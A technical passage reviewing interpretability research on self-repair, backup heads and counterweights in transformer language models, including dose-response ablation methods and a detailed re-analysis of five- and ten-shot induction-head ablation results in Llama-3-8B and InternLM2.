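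In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in the 32-layer model Chinchilla 7B. They used 1,209 short factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. At the last token, they replaced one attention layer's output with that layer's output on other prompts, and measured how much each remaining layer raised or lowered the logit of the model's top answer.

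After an ablation, a later attention layer compensated. Late perceptron layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. Attention layers accounted for much of the compensation after ablations in early layers, but the perceptrons accounted for nearly all of it after an ablation at layer 23.

Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, might teach a model to keep backups. Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause of backups.

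### Widespread, partial and noisy self-repair

Rushing and Nanda tested single heads on ordinary text rather than whole layers on factual prompts. They ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens from the Pile, replaced one head's output at a time with its output on unrelated text, and compared the fall in the correct token's logit with the head's direct contribution to it. They repeated the measurement in other models, focusing on the 2% of tokens where each head contributed most. They found self-repair after replacing many of the heads in later layers, across several model families and sizes.

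The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. For the same head, later components sometimes compensated for almost none of the loss and sometimes for more than all of it, so that the model did better without the head. An average repair of 50% could therefore come from many prompts with no repair and many with full repair.

Part of the effect comes from arithmetic. Before a transformer converts the residual stream into logits, it divides the stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the division shrinks everything else less. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and $g$ is the head's direct contribution, removing the head changes the logit by

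$$\left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} \; - \; \frac{S}{S'}\, g .$$

Suppose a correct token has a logit of 10, of which a head contributes 0.5. If ablating the head makes the divisor 2% smaller in this sense ($S/S' = 1.02$), the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed what it does. For one head of Pythia-160M, the divisor became smaller on 91% of the selected tokens when the head's output was replaced with its output on unrelated text, and on all of them when it was replaced with zeros. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider the figure only a rough guide.

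The rescaling also widens the gap between two logits, so measuring log-odds doesn't remove its effect. A researcher running the four-curve test can hold the divisor at its intact value and check whether $R$ shrinks.

Individual neurons account for another part of the compensation. In the last perceptron layer of Pythia-160M, the neuron that did most to offset an ablation typically suppressed the correct token before the ablation and suppressed it less afterward. In Llama-7B, the most helpful neuron replaced at least 10% of one ablated head's contribution on over 40% of the selected tokens. But the neurons involved varied across prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens tested. A fixed group B chosen from a few prompts could therefore miss most of the compensation on others.

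Rushing and Nanda also informally observe that previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to undergo self-repair. If so, the heads most often linked to in-context learning may be among those least affected by self-repair. But Rushing and Nanda measured each head's direct contribution to the logits, and a previous-token head affects the logits mostly by passing information to other heads.

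### A positive R without a backup

Suppose that A adds 1.0 to the log-odds and that B, further on, subtracts 70% of whatever A has written. B is a counterweight. Removing A also removes B's reason to subtract anything, so the model loses only 0.3. A real backup that restores 70% of A's work would produce exactly the same loss:

| | Intact | A removed | B removed | Both removed | $d_A$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
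| B is a backup | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| B is a counterweight | 0.3 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

$R$ is the same in both cases, so a positive $R$ doesn't prove that B can do A's job. The separate curves distinguish the two cases. If B is a counterweight, removing it alone improves the model, and removing it after A makes no difference. If B is a backup, removing it alone changes nothing, but removing it after A does serious damage. To claim that B is a backup, one therefore needs both a positive $R$ and a joint deficit well above $d_A$.

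Measuring self-repair by removing only A doesn't show whether a later component normally cancels A or steps in only if A fails. McGrath and colleagues distinguish the two in a toy model with one component of each kind. Chinchilla 7B seemed to contain both kinds.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that what researchers have taken for the recruitment of backups is the release of counterweights that were already active.

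A conventional ablation measures only the intact state and one damaged state, which isn't enough to distinguish a linear change from a step. The researchers therefore varied the damage continuously. They asked four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) whether statements were true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. For each model, they kept the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs, and measured the margin between the logits for "true" and "false".

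In each model, they identified one or two neurons, the core, that carried 53% to 57% of the effect on this margin. If a core neuron has the value $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, with midpoint $m$, a dose $\lambda$ sets it to

$$a(\lambda) = m + \lambda\,\frac{a - a'}{2} .$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged. A dose of 0 removes the difference between the true and false statements but keeps everything they share, and a dose of −1 gives the neuron the value it has on the other statement in the pair.

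Every ordinary ablation corresponds to some dose, but the researcher doesn't choose it. If a neuron has a value of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, setting it to zero is a dose of −2 for the true statement, which pushes the neuron well past its value for the false one. For the false statement, setting it to zero is a dose of +2, which doubles its normal signal. Mean ablation is close to a dose of 0 on average, but it can be far from 0 for individual pairs, especially when $a$ and $a'$ are close together. The choice of replacement value can therefore determine how much compensation a study finds.

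At each dose, the researchers measured what a later unit contributed by giving it the value it would have on the partner statement and recording how much the margin fell. The change in this contribution, compared with the intact model, is almost the same quantity as $R$. It is the cost of disturbing B after A has been disturbed, minus the cost of disturbing B alone. Across the range from 1 to −1, the contribution approximately followed a straight line,

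$$E(\lambda) = o + \gamma\lambda ,$$

where $o$ is what the unit contributes without any signal from the core. If $\gamma$ is negative, the unit is a counterweight, and weakening the core makes it more helpful. If $\gamma$ is positive, the unit is a relay that passes on the core's signal and becomes less helpful as the core weakens. At any dose below 1, a counterweight gives a positive $R$, and a relay gives a negative one, like a step in series.

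The units, which the paper calls directions, are single neurons or comparable parts of a layer's weights. Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero. These comprised 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Of the remaining 13, seven had a slope close to zero and six narrowly missed the threshold for significance.

The strongest counterweight in Qwen is an example of release. According to its fitted line, it contributes about −2.95 to the margin in the intact model, −1.79 at a dose of 0 and −0.63 at a dose of −1. The compensation at a dose of 0 is therefore 1.16, but the neuron's contribution still counts against the right answer, so it hasn't taken over the core's role.

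### Telling release from recruitment

The shape of the dose response separates the two accounts. Compare a counterweight with a hypothetical backup that stays idle until half of the main signal has gone:

| Dose on the main component | Contribution of a counterweight | Contribution of a backup with a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
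| 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Both contributions rise by 1.0 between the intact state and complete removal. Only intermediate doses show that one rises steadily while the other stays flat at first and then rises quickly.

Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then took new measurements at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines predicted the new points with a typical error of 9% of each unit's range, and explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. A long flat stretch followed by a sharp rise would have produced much larger errors, so the small errors are good evidence against a simple switch in most of the units tested.

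It is weaker evidence that the response is exactly linear. A quadratic curve and joining neighbouring measurements both predicted the new points better than the line did, although the curvature was small. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levelled off. The count of 68 also depends only on whether each unit's slope differs from zero, not on whether its response is linear.

A straight line is still consistent with one version of recruitment. Under a hypothesis that Rushing and Nanda discuss, the stream holds a draft of the answer and each layer corrects whatever error remains. A later head that corrected the error in proportion to its size would also produce a line, so the useful evidence is what the unit does before any damage. Most of the strong counterweights opposed the right answer in the intact models, which is hard to reconcile with a backup that sits idle until it is needed. But a few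 supported the right answer all along and supported it more when the core weakened. One unit in Mistral contributes about 0.22 in the intact model and 0.30 at a dose of 0. It meets the definition of a counterweight, but in a four-curve test it would behave like a weak backup.

The researchers also looked only for units whose output weights favoured or suppressed words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 describes those units and not the models as a whole. In the three models with two core neurons, the counterweights the researchers tracked restored only 6% to 11% of the lost margin, or 11% to 27% in the versions without instruction tuning. Other components may respond differently, including the attention layers whose contribution grew in Chinchilla 7B.

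Rescaling of the residual stream explained at most 4.5% of the compensation checked, much less than Rushing and Nanda found. The difference probably comes from the type of intervention, since deleting a signal shrinks the stream but swapping it for its opposite doesn't necessarily do so.

Disturbing one core neuron at a time can also understate its importance if another core neuron compensates for it. In Mistral, disturbing two core neurons together at low doses made the later units respond by more than the sum of the separate responses. In Gemma, the combined response was smaller than the sum. At a dose of −1, it averaged 0.43, while the separate responses averaged 0.34 and 0.13, which add up to 0.47.

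Ahmad and colleagues also varied the dose on two layer 9 name movers in GPT-2 small and measured ten heads in the two layers above. Seven of the ten heads responded linearly to the dose, including five of the seven backup name movers, and all the heads that responded linearly were counterweights. The steepest slope, by a factor of seven, belonged to a head that earlier work had identified as suppressing whatever token the model currently favours. Much of the compensation in this circuit therefore seems to come from this head suppressing less. The backup name movers also respond, but more weakly.

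One of the ten heads had a response curve that bent back on itself. This head received much of its information through the suppressing head, and when the researchers also held the suppressing head at its partner value, the curve became almost straight. A bend in a dose response that looks like a backup switching on can therefore come from an intermediate component that the experiment did not hold fixed.

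### How widely the work is spread

A model can withstand ablations without having any backup, because many of its heads do little. Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues gave an early large-scale example in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2023). They ranked OPT-66B's 4,608 attention heads by how sensitive the loss was to each head's output, then set the lowest-ranked heads to zero, 10% at a time. Average accuracy on 14 tasks changed little until about 70% of the heads had been removed.

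The experiment kept the most important heads throughout, so this result doesn't establish massive redundancy. An idle backup head would rank low because it does little in the intact model, and the researchers would have removed it early without noticing any effect. Testing whether the lower 70% can back up the top 30% would require removing the top heads first, measuring the remaining performance, and then removing heads from the lower group.

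They combined two kinds of ablation. With five examples in the prompt and one shared ranking for all the tasks, average accuracy was 59% for the intact model, 53% without 70% of the heads, 56% without 20% of the perceptron layers, and 46% without both. The deficits are 6, 3 and 13 percentage points, so $R$ is 4 points. With 60% of the heads removed instead, the deficits are 2, 3 and 4 points, so $R$ is −1.

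Rounding alone could shift each of these values by up to 2 points. The larger value is still positive, which fits with heads and perceptrons partly compensating for each other once the damage is severe. But accuracy averaged over 14 tasks with different chance levels is a poor substitute for log-odds, and a model close to collapse may also become fragile in ways unrelated to backup.

Training can change how much a model depends on its induction heads. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained models with 130 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters, using the same amount of computation for all models of the same size. They trained one model of each size only on natural text. For the others, they added short sequences of random tokens, each followed by a copy, a reversed copy, or one of the two at random. At first they placed these sequences before half of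 the natural texts, then gradually reduced that share to zero.

They then ablated the 2% of heads in each layer with the highest induction scores and measured accuracy on 19 simple tasks, by default with ten examples. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy, with the change from ablating the same number of random heads in brackets:

| Training text | 130 million | 500 million | 1 billion |
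|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −22.6 (+17.0) | −14.6 (−4.2) | −19.5 (−4.0) |
| With copies | −4.9 (+7.3) | −10.3 (+3.8) | −14.5 (−2.6) |
| With reversed copies | −5.3 (+5.3) | −8.3 (−1.2) | −12.9 (+0.7) |
| With both | −19.2 (0.0) | −12.5 (0.0) | −8.7 (−4.0) |

At every model size, removing the top induction heads hurt the model trained only on natural text the most. Sabry and Belz conclude that training on natural text alone concentrates induction in a few heads, while adding copying data spreads it over several heads that may serve as backups.

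The controls make this less certain. Ablating random heads raised accuracy by 17% in the smallest natural-text model, so an ablation of this size can change the result a lot for unrelated reasons. Subtracting the effect of ablating random heads also changes the order at 500 million parameters, where the natural-text model then loses 10.4 points, less than the model trained with copies (14.1) or the one trained with both (12.5). At 1 billion parameters, the natural-text model still loses the most, but only slightly more than the model trained with reversed copies (15.5 points against 13.6).

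A smaller loss also doesn't show that other heads can take over. Each induction head might supply a small, separate part of the evidence, or the tasks might depend less on induction in that model. Removing the top heads alone, the next-best heads alone, and then both groups together would distinguish heads that can replace each other from heads that each contribute separately.

### Evidence along the context axis

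These studies used very different amounts of context:

| Study | Context in the prompts | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| *The Hydra Effect* | Short factual prompts | Layer ablated |
| *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* | Running text, pooled over positions | Head ablated |
| Ahmad and colleagues | One statement, no examples | Dose |
| Bansal and colleagues | Zero, one or five examples | Share of components removed |
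| *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* | Ten examples by default | Training text |

Only Bansal and colleagues varied the number of examples under ablation, testing zero, one and five. Removing 70% of the heads and 20% of the perceptron layers lowered performance by 5 percentage points with no examples and 13 with five. Removing 70% of the heads and 10% of the perceptron layers lowered it by 6 points with one example and 10 with five. In both cases the drop was larger with more examples, as it would be if the removed components helped the model learn from them.

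But the researchers made a new ranking for each number of examples, so they didn't remove exactly the same components each time. The rankings were only moderately similar, with a correlation of 0.41 between those for one and five examples and 0.37 between those for zero and five. These correlations indicate that many of the same heads matter with and without examples, but they are low enough that others could become important as the prompt grows.

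McGrath and colleagues listed the role of sequence length as an open question. The true-or-false results do not settle it either, because that study used prompts with examples only to train a separate intervention. If counterweights behave the same way during few-shot learning, their opposition should grow along with the main component's evidence. Ablating the main component would then reduce that opposition, offsetting a constant share of the lost evidence at every shot count. The deficit would be smaller than the component's true contribution, but the curve would still rise more slowly, and the counterweights alone would not delay its start.

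Repeating the dose experiment at two, ten and fifty shots would test this prediction. The researcher would plot each later unit's contribution against the strength of the main component's signal, with all three shot counts on the same plot. For a counterweight, all the points should fall on one line. A backup that works only with enough examples would depart from that line at the higher shot counts. At those counts, removing the backup and the main component together should also start to reduce performance by more than the two separate removals combined.

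## A worked reading of published five-shot and ten-shot results

Crosbie and Shutova ran the same ablations on the same tasks with five examples and with ten, so their results are good practice for reading a change in a learning curve. Two points can't establish a curve's shape, but they can rule out some shapes and show what a researcher would need to measure next.

### The experiment

Crosbie and Shutova tested Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304. To find induction heads, they gave each model 50 random tokens repeated four times. They gave each head a prefix-matching score, which is its average attention to the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token. They then mean-ablated the top 1% or 3% of heads (about 10 or 31 in Llama, and 23 or 69 in InternLM2). As controls, they ablated equal numbers of random heads from the same layers.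 In separate runs they used attention knockout, which leaves the top heads running but blocks their induction pattern.

Two of their tasks show the contrast best. In Repetition, the model labels a four-letter sequence "Foo" if it repeats a pair of letters, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if the letters are random. In WordSeq 1, "Foo" means a fruit and an animal ("grape shark") and "Bar" means a piece of furniture and a profession ("couch soldier"). The prompts don't explain the labels, so the intact models score about 50% with no examples. Each score is an average over three random choices of examples. These are Llama's accuracies, in percent:

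| Task | Shots | Intact | Top 1% ablated | Top 3% ablated | Random 1% ablated | Random 3% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 5 | 67.3 | 61.9 | 50.0 | 64.9 | 62.6 |
| Repetition | 10 | 91.3 | 59.7 | 51.5 | 85.9 | 79.7 |
| WordSeq 1 | 5 | 83.1 | 72.1 | 51.6 | 82.1 | 78.8 |
| WordSeq 1 | 10 | 99.4 | 96.2 | 69.4 | 99.3 | 98.3 |

Calculating differences from the accuracies is safer than copying the printed ones. For five-shot Repetition with the top 1% ablated, the paper prints a drop of 6.4 points, but accuracy falls from 67.3 to 61.9, a drop of 5.4. With zero ablation, accuracy falls to 60.9, a drop of 6.4, so the printed figure may be left over from that version.

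### Candidate shapes

| Ablation | Accuracy, 5 to 10 shots | Candidate shape | Main rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, top 1% | 61.9 to 59.7 | Plateau | Very slow rise, bias towards one label |
| Repetition, top 3% | 50.0 to 51.5 | Plateau at chance | Delayed start after ten shots |
| Repetition, random 1% | 64.9 to 85.9 | Slightly slower rise | General damage that grows with prompt length |
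| WordSeq 1, top 1% | 72.1 to 96.2 | Slower rise | Delayed start, slightly lower ceiling |
| WordSeq 1, top 3% | 51.6 to 69.4 | Delayed start | Much slower rise |

On Repetition, the intact model gained 24 points between five and ten shots, while the model without its top 1% of induction heads lost 2.2. The test set had 500 sequences, so sampling error on the ablated model's change is up to about 6 points either way. Its true change could be a gain of about 4 points, but not one close to 24.

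The 3% result doesn't prove that no route is left for Repetition, even though accuracy stayed at chance. The ablated model may need more than ten examples. Under the same ablation, accuracy on WordSeq 1 was also near chance at five shots but reached 69.4% by ten, and the intact model needs more examples for Repetition than for WordSeq 1.

The random ablations also did more harm at ten shots than at five. On Repetition, ablating a random 3% of heads lowered the score by 4.7 points at five shots and 11.6 at ten, so some of the growing deficit from ablating induction heads may be general damage. With zero ablation, however, a random 3% lowered the score by only 0.1 points at ten shots. The random heads for zero ablation came from any layer except the last, so the larger loss under mean ablation could come from either the replacement values or the layers sampled.

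### A plateau or a bias towards one label

Half of the Repetition sequences have a pattern and half don't, so a model that always answers "Bar" scores 50%. An accuracy of about 60% could mean that the model gets 60% of both kinds right, or that it gets 95% of the random sequences right and only 25% of the patterned ones.

*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* provides evidence for such a bias. The study recreated these tasks for Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the model, and reported recall, the share of each class labeled correctly. With ten examples, ablating three or more induction heads lowered recall on the patterned letter sequences by 75 to 77 percentage points. Ablating three heads raised recall on the random sequences.

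The study also found broken outputs after these ablations. It treated whatever token followed the query as the answer, so a broken output would count against recall. Crosbie and Shutova compared only the probabilities of the permitted labels. This comparison can't detect broken output, so their plateau is less likely to come from a failure to produce a label, though a bias toward particular labels could still cause it.

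The two studies' results conflict more seriously on word pairs. In the remade version, recall on patterned pairs fell by 53 to 63 points. In the original, Llama still scored 96.2% with about ten heads ablated, so even if every error were in one class, recall for that class would be about 92%. Differences in the model, the scoring and the ablation method may all contribute.

The task is another likely reason. In the original WordSeq 1, the "Bar" pairs follow a fixed relation of their own, which the remade version replaced with a mixture of relations. The fixed relation makes the original easier because a single word is enough to identify the label, such as "grape" for "Foo" or "couch" for "Bar".

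A four-way version of WordSeq 1 removes this shortcut by also pairing fruits with professions and furniture with animals. With 20 examples, ablating the top 1% lowered Llama's accuracy from 78.3% to 55.2%. A model that used only one of the two words could narrow the answer to two labels, which would give 50% accuracy. If the ablated model were using this rule, its wrong answers would usually still match one of the two words.

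### WordSeq 1 in log-odds

On WordSeq 1, ablating the top 1% cost 11.0 points at five shots and 3.2 at ten. Additional examples seem to make up for most of the damage. In log-odds, the gap instead triples:

| Scale | Gap at 5 shots | Gap at 10 shots |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, in percentage points | 11.0 | 3.2 |
| Log-odds | 0.64 | 1.88 |
| Log-odds, with a floor of 50% | 0.91 | 1.91 |
| Probit | 0.37 | 0.74 |

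(The probit scale is an alternative to log-odds based on the normal distribution.)

At five shots, the ablated model has an error rate of 27.9% and the intact model 16.9%, so the ablation multiplies errors by about 1.7. At ten shots, the rates are 3.8% and 0.6%, a factor of about six. Log-odds reflect these ratios, but the difference in accuracy is necessarily small when both models are near 100%.

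*Discourse on measurement* describes the same problem of scale for recall rates in memory experiments, and *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* describes it for judgements of whether statements are true. The shrinking accuracy gap therefore isn't evidence that another component took over.

The log-odds here come from average accuracy, not from the probabilities the model gave on each item.

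With that caveat, the figures fit a slower rise quite well. The intact model starts near 50%, or log-odds of zero, and reaches log-odds of 1.59 at five shots and 5.11 at ten. If the ablated model starts there too, its deficit is 40% of the intact model's gain at five shots and 37% at ten. The additive account predicts that this share stays constant. WordSeq 2, a similar task with other categories, gives 49% and 43%. On Repetition the share rises from 33% to 83%, so a single reduced rate doesn't fit that task.

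A delayed start fits WordSeq 1 about as well. If the intact model's log-odds rise linearly between the measured points, it reaches the ablated model's five-shot score at about 3.0 shots and its ten-shot score at about 7.3. The ablated model is therefore about 2.0 shots behind at five shots and 2.7 behind at ten. This is close to a fixed delay, and the gap in log-odds grows only because the intact curve steepens after five shots.

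The model's circuits may also explain why one task suffers more than the other. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* describes two sets of heads in Llama-2-7b, one that copies exact tokens and another that copies the meaning of words. Removing the token heads hurt copying nonsense much sooner than it hurt tasks based on meaning. Scoring heads on random tokens probably picks out mostly token heads. If Llama-3-8B has a similar division, its meaning heads could still group "grape" with "mango" but would help little with X H X H.

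### How uncertain 99.4% is

WordSeq 1 has 512 test items, so 99.4% means about three errors per run. One error more or less hardly changes the accuracy but changes the log-odds by about 0.3 to 0.4.

The usual error bar, which assumes a normal distribution, would run from 98.8% to 100.1%, exceeding the maximum possible score. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show that such intervals are often too narrow for small test sets, and recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) also finds the usual interval least reliable when samples are small and accuracy is high.

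With three errors in 512, the 95% Wilson interval for accuracy is 98.3% to 99.8%, or 4.1 to 6.2 in log-odds. Even if the ablated model's 96.2% were exact, the log-odds gap at ten shots could be from 0.8 to 3.0. At the lower end, it would be barely larger than the 0.64 at five shots, and the two curves would be nearly parallel. The gap probably grows from five to ten shots, but this is not certain.

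Pooling the three runs gives about nine errors in 1,536 answers, which would narrow the interval to between 98.9% and 99.7%. This treats the answers as independent, but the runs use different examples with the same test items, so a difficult item may go wrong in all three. The correct interval is therefore probably between the two in width.

### Tasks with a zero-shot score

For ordinary language tasks, Crosbie and Shutova also tested the ablated models without examples, which adds a third point. SUBJ asks whether a sentence is subjective, and RTE asks whether one statement follows from another. Llama's accuracies were:

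| Task | Condition | 0 shots | 5 shots | 10 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ | Intact | 52.6 | 58.1 | 74.7 |
| SUBJ | Top 1% ablated | 52.7 | 54.8 | 60.7 |
| SUBJ | Top 3% ablated | 50.6 | 54.8 | 60.3 |
| RTE | Intact | 71.1 | 79.5 | 79.4 |
| RTE | Top 1% ablated | 67.2 | 74.5 | 72.6 |
| RTE | Top 3% ablated | 66.4 | 71.1 | 67.8 |

SUBJ is the study's best candidate for a slower rise. Ablating the top 1% did not change the zero-shot score, but in log-odds it removed 60% of the intact model's gain at five shots and 66% at ten. On RTE, the same ablation lowered the zero-shot score by 3.9 points, so more than half of the 6.8-point drop at ten shots could be unrelated to in-context learning.

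Crosbie and Shutova report reductions in ten-shot benefit as percentages, which become erratic when the benefit is small. On the reading questions in BoolQ, ten examples raised the intact Llama's accuracy by only 1.8 points. Ablating the top 3% of heads turned this gain into a loss of 5.8 points. The reduction is more than 400%, mainly because the change is divided by 1.8.

Changing the labels while keeping the same reviews gives a cleaner comparison. SST-2 asks whether a film review is positive or negative, and the intact Llama scores 92.4% without examples. With ten examples and the usual labels, ablating the top 1% of heads lowered accuracy only from 94.6% to 92.5%. With "Foo" and "Bar" as the labels, the same ablation lowered it from 94.0% to 70.7%. These heads therefore seem to matter most when the model has to learn from the examples what the labels mean.

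On SST-2 with unrelated labels, ablating 3% of heads instead of 1% lowered accuracy only to 70.5%. On SUBJ and a hate-speech task, ablating 1% had already reduced accuracy to about 50%, which left little room to drop. SST-2 accuracy stayed well above chance, so a floor effect can't explain why it didn't fall further. The model may still have another way to do the task. InternLM2 scored 92.3% on this version of SST-2 without its top 3% of heads, compared with 94.1% intact, so it depends far less on these heads here.

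### InternLM2 on Repetition

With ten examples, InternLM2 scored 88.1% on Repetition when intact, 73.4% without the top 1% of heads and 72.5% without the top 3%. Ablating about 46 more heads cost only 0.9 points. There are several possible explanations:

- The additional heads do little on this task.
- A backup route outside the top 3% does the remaining work.
- Some of the additional heads normally work against the right answer, so removing them offsets the loss of helpful ones.
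- The average outputs that replaced the heads preserve something useful.
- Sampling error hides a real difference. Each score is uncertain by about 4 points.

The replacement values probably matter. With zeros in place of averages, accuracy was 73.2% without the top 1% of heads and 68.7% without the top 3%, so removing the additional heads lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. Removing them had a larger effect on the four-way WordSeq 1 task, where accuracy was 68.8% with the top 1% zeroed and 37.3% with the top 3% zeroed.

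InternLM2 still learns from additional examples without its top heads. Between five and ten shots, its accuracy rose from 63.3% to 73.2% without the top 1% and from 60.8% to 68.7% without the top 3%, again with zero ablation. Llama's accuracy fell from 60.9% to 59.5% without its top 1%. InternLM2's gains are consistent with backup heads taking over after the ablation, but heads that always shared the work would produce the same scores. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that removing one mechanism can't show whether it is the only one.

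### Full ablation and knockout

Comparing knockout with full ablation can show how much of a head's work depends on its induction pattern. The accuracies with ten examples were:

| Model and task | Intact | 1% ablated | 1% knockout | 3% ablated | 3% knockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 65.3 | 51.5 | 58.7 |
| Llama, WordSeq 1 | 99.4 | 96.2 | 97.3 | 69.4 | 82.2 |
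| InternLM2, Repetition | 88.1 | 73.4 | 72.1 | 72.5 | 61.2 |

For Llama on Repetition, knockout did 82% as much damage as ablation, whether it affected 1% or 3% of the heads. Most of what these heads contribute probably depends on the blocked attention, although knockout can also do harm by redirecting attention to irrelevant tokens.

The knockout blocked less in the letter tasks than in the word tasks. In the letter tasks, Crosbie and Shutova blocked attention only to labels, newlines and colons that had followed similar tokens, so the heads could still compare letters. In the word tasks, they also blocked attention to words by category. In one WordSeq 1 prompt, Llama's top-scoring head attended from the last colon mostly to earlier labels, especially the correct one. For Repetition, the knockout may therefore have worked mainly by stopping the model from looking up labels.

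On WordSeq 1, Llama did better with 3% of its heads under knockout than with the same heads ablated, and the advantage grew from 5.3 points at five shots to 12.8 at ten. It also grew in log-odds, from about 0.2 to 0.7, so the accuracy scale doesn't explain the increase. Besides following the induction pattern, the heads seem to do something that becomes more useful as examples accumulate.

In InternLM2, knockout of 3% of heads lowered accuracy much more than ablation did, so accuracy on this task can fall below about 72%. But a misdirected head can also damage the output of a backup route, so the lower score isn't evidence against a backup.

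### Measurements that would decide

Testing more shot counts would help most. Repetition needs counts above ten. If accuracy without the top 1% is still about 60% at 20 and 40 shots, the plateau is real. If accuracy climbs, the ablated model was still learning at ten shots, either because it learned more slowly or because it started later. WordSeq 1 needs counts below five, because the intact model is almost perfect by ten. At two shots, the ablated model would score about 59% if ablation reduced the rate of learning by 40%, but 50% if it delayed learning by two shots. That difference should be visible with 512 items.

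Five examples also can't be split evenly between two labels, so one label has to appear more often. A damaged model that follows the more common label would do worse at five shots for that reason alone. Ten examples, or any other even number, can be split evenly to avoid this.

Recording the log-odds of the right label for every prompt would address the ceiling at 99.4%. Averaging them separately for "Foo" and "Bar" items would expose a bias towards one label. If the ablation only pushed the model towards "Bar", the average would fall for "Foo" items and rise by the same amount for "Bar" items. Item-level results also allow paired tests. Şahin and colleagues used McNemar's test, which depends only on the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

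Researchers should also repeat the ablation while leaving the top function vector heads intact, as Yin and Steinhardt did and as Kapl and colleagues did. If the Repetition plateau then disappears, heads with both roles probably caused it.

Testing the backup explanation for InternLM2 requires a joint ablation and the $R(N)$ test, with the top 1% of heads as the first group. Candidates for the second group should come from the whole model, because a head that backs up induction needn't have a high prefix-matching score.

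Performance after the single ablations must also be high enough for the joint ablation to lower it further. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* ablated induction heads together with neurons that become more active in repetitive text, and pattern recognition broke down almost completely. But removing a few heads without the neurons had already cut recall by about 75 points on the letter tasks, so recall had little further to fall. Ablating fewer heads, or measuring log-odds, would make it possible to tell whether one component backs up the other or both are parts of the same route.
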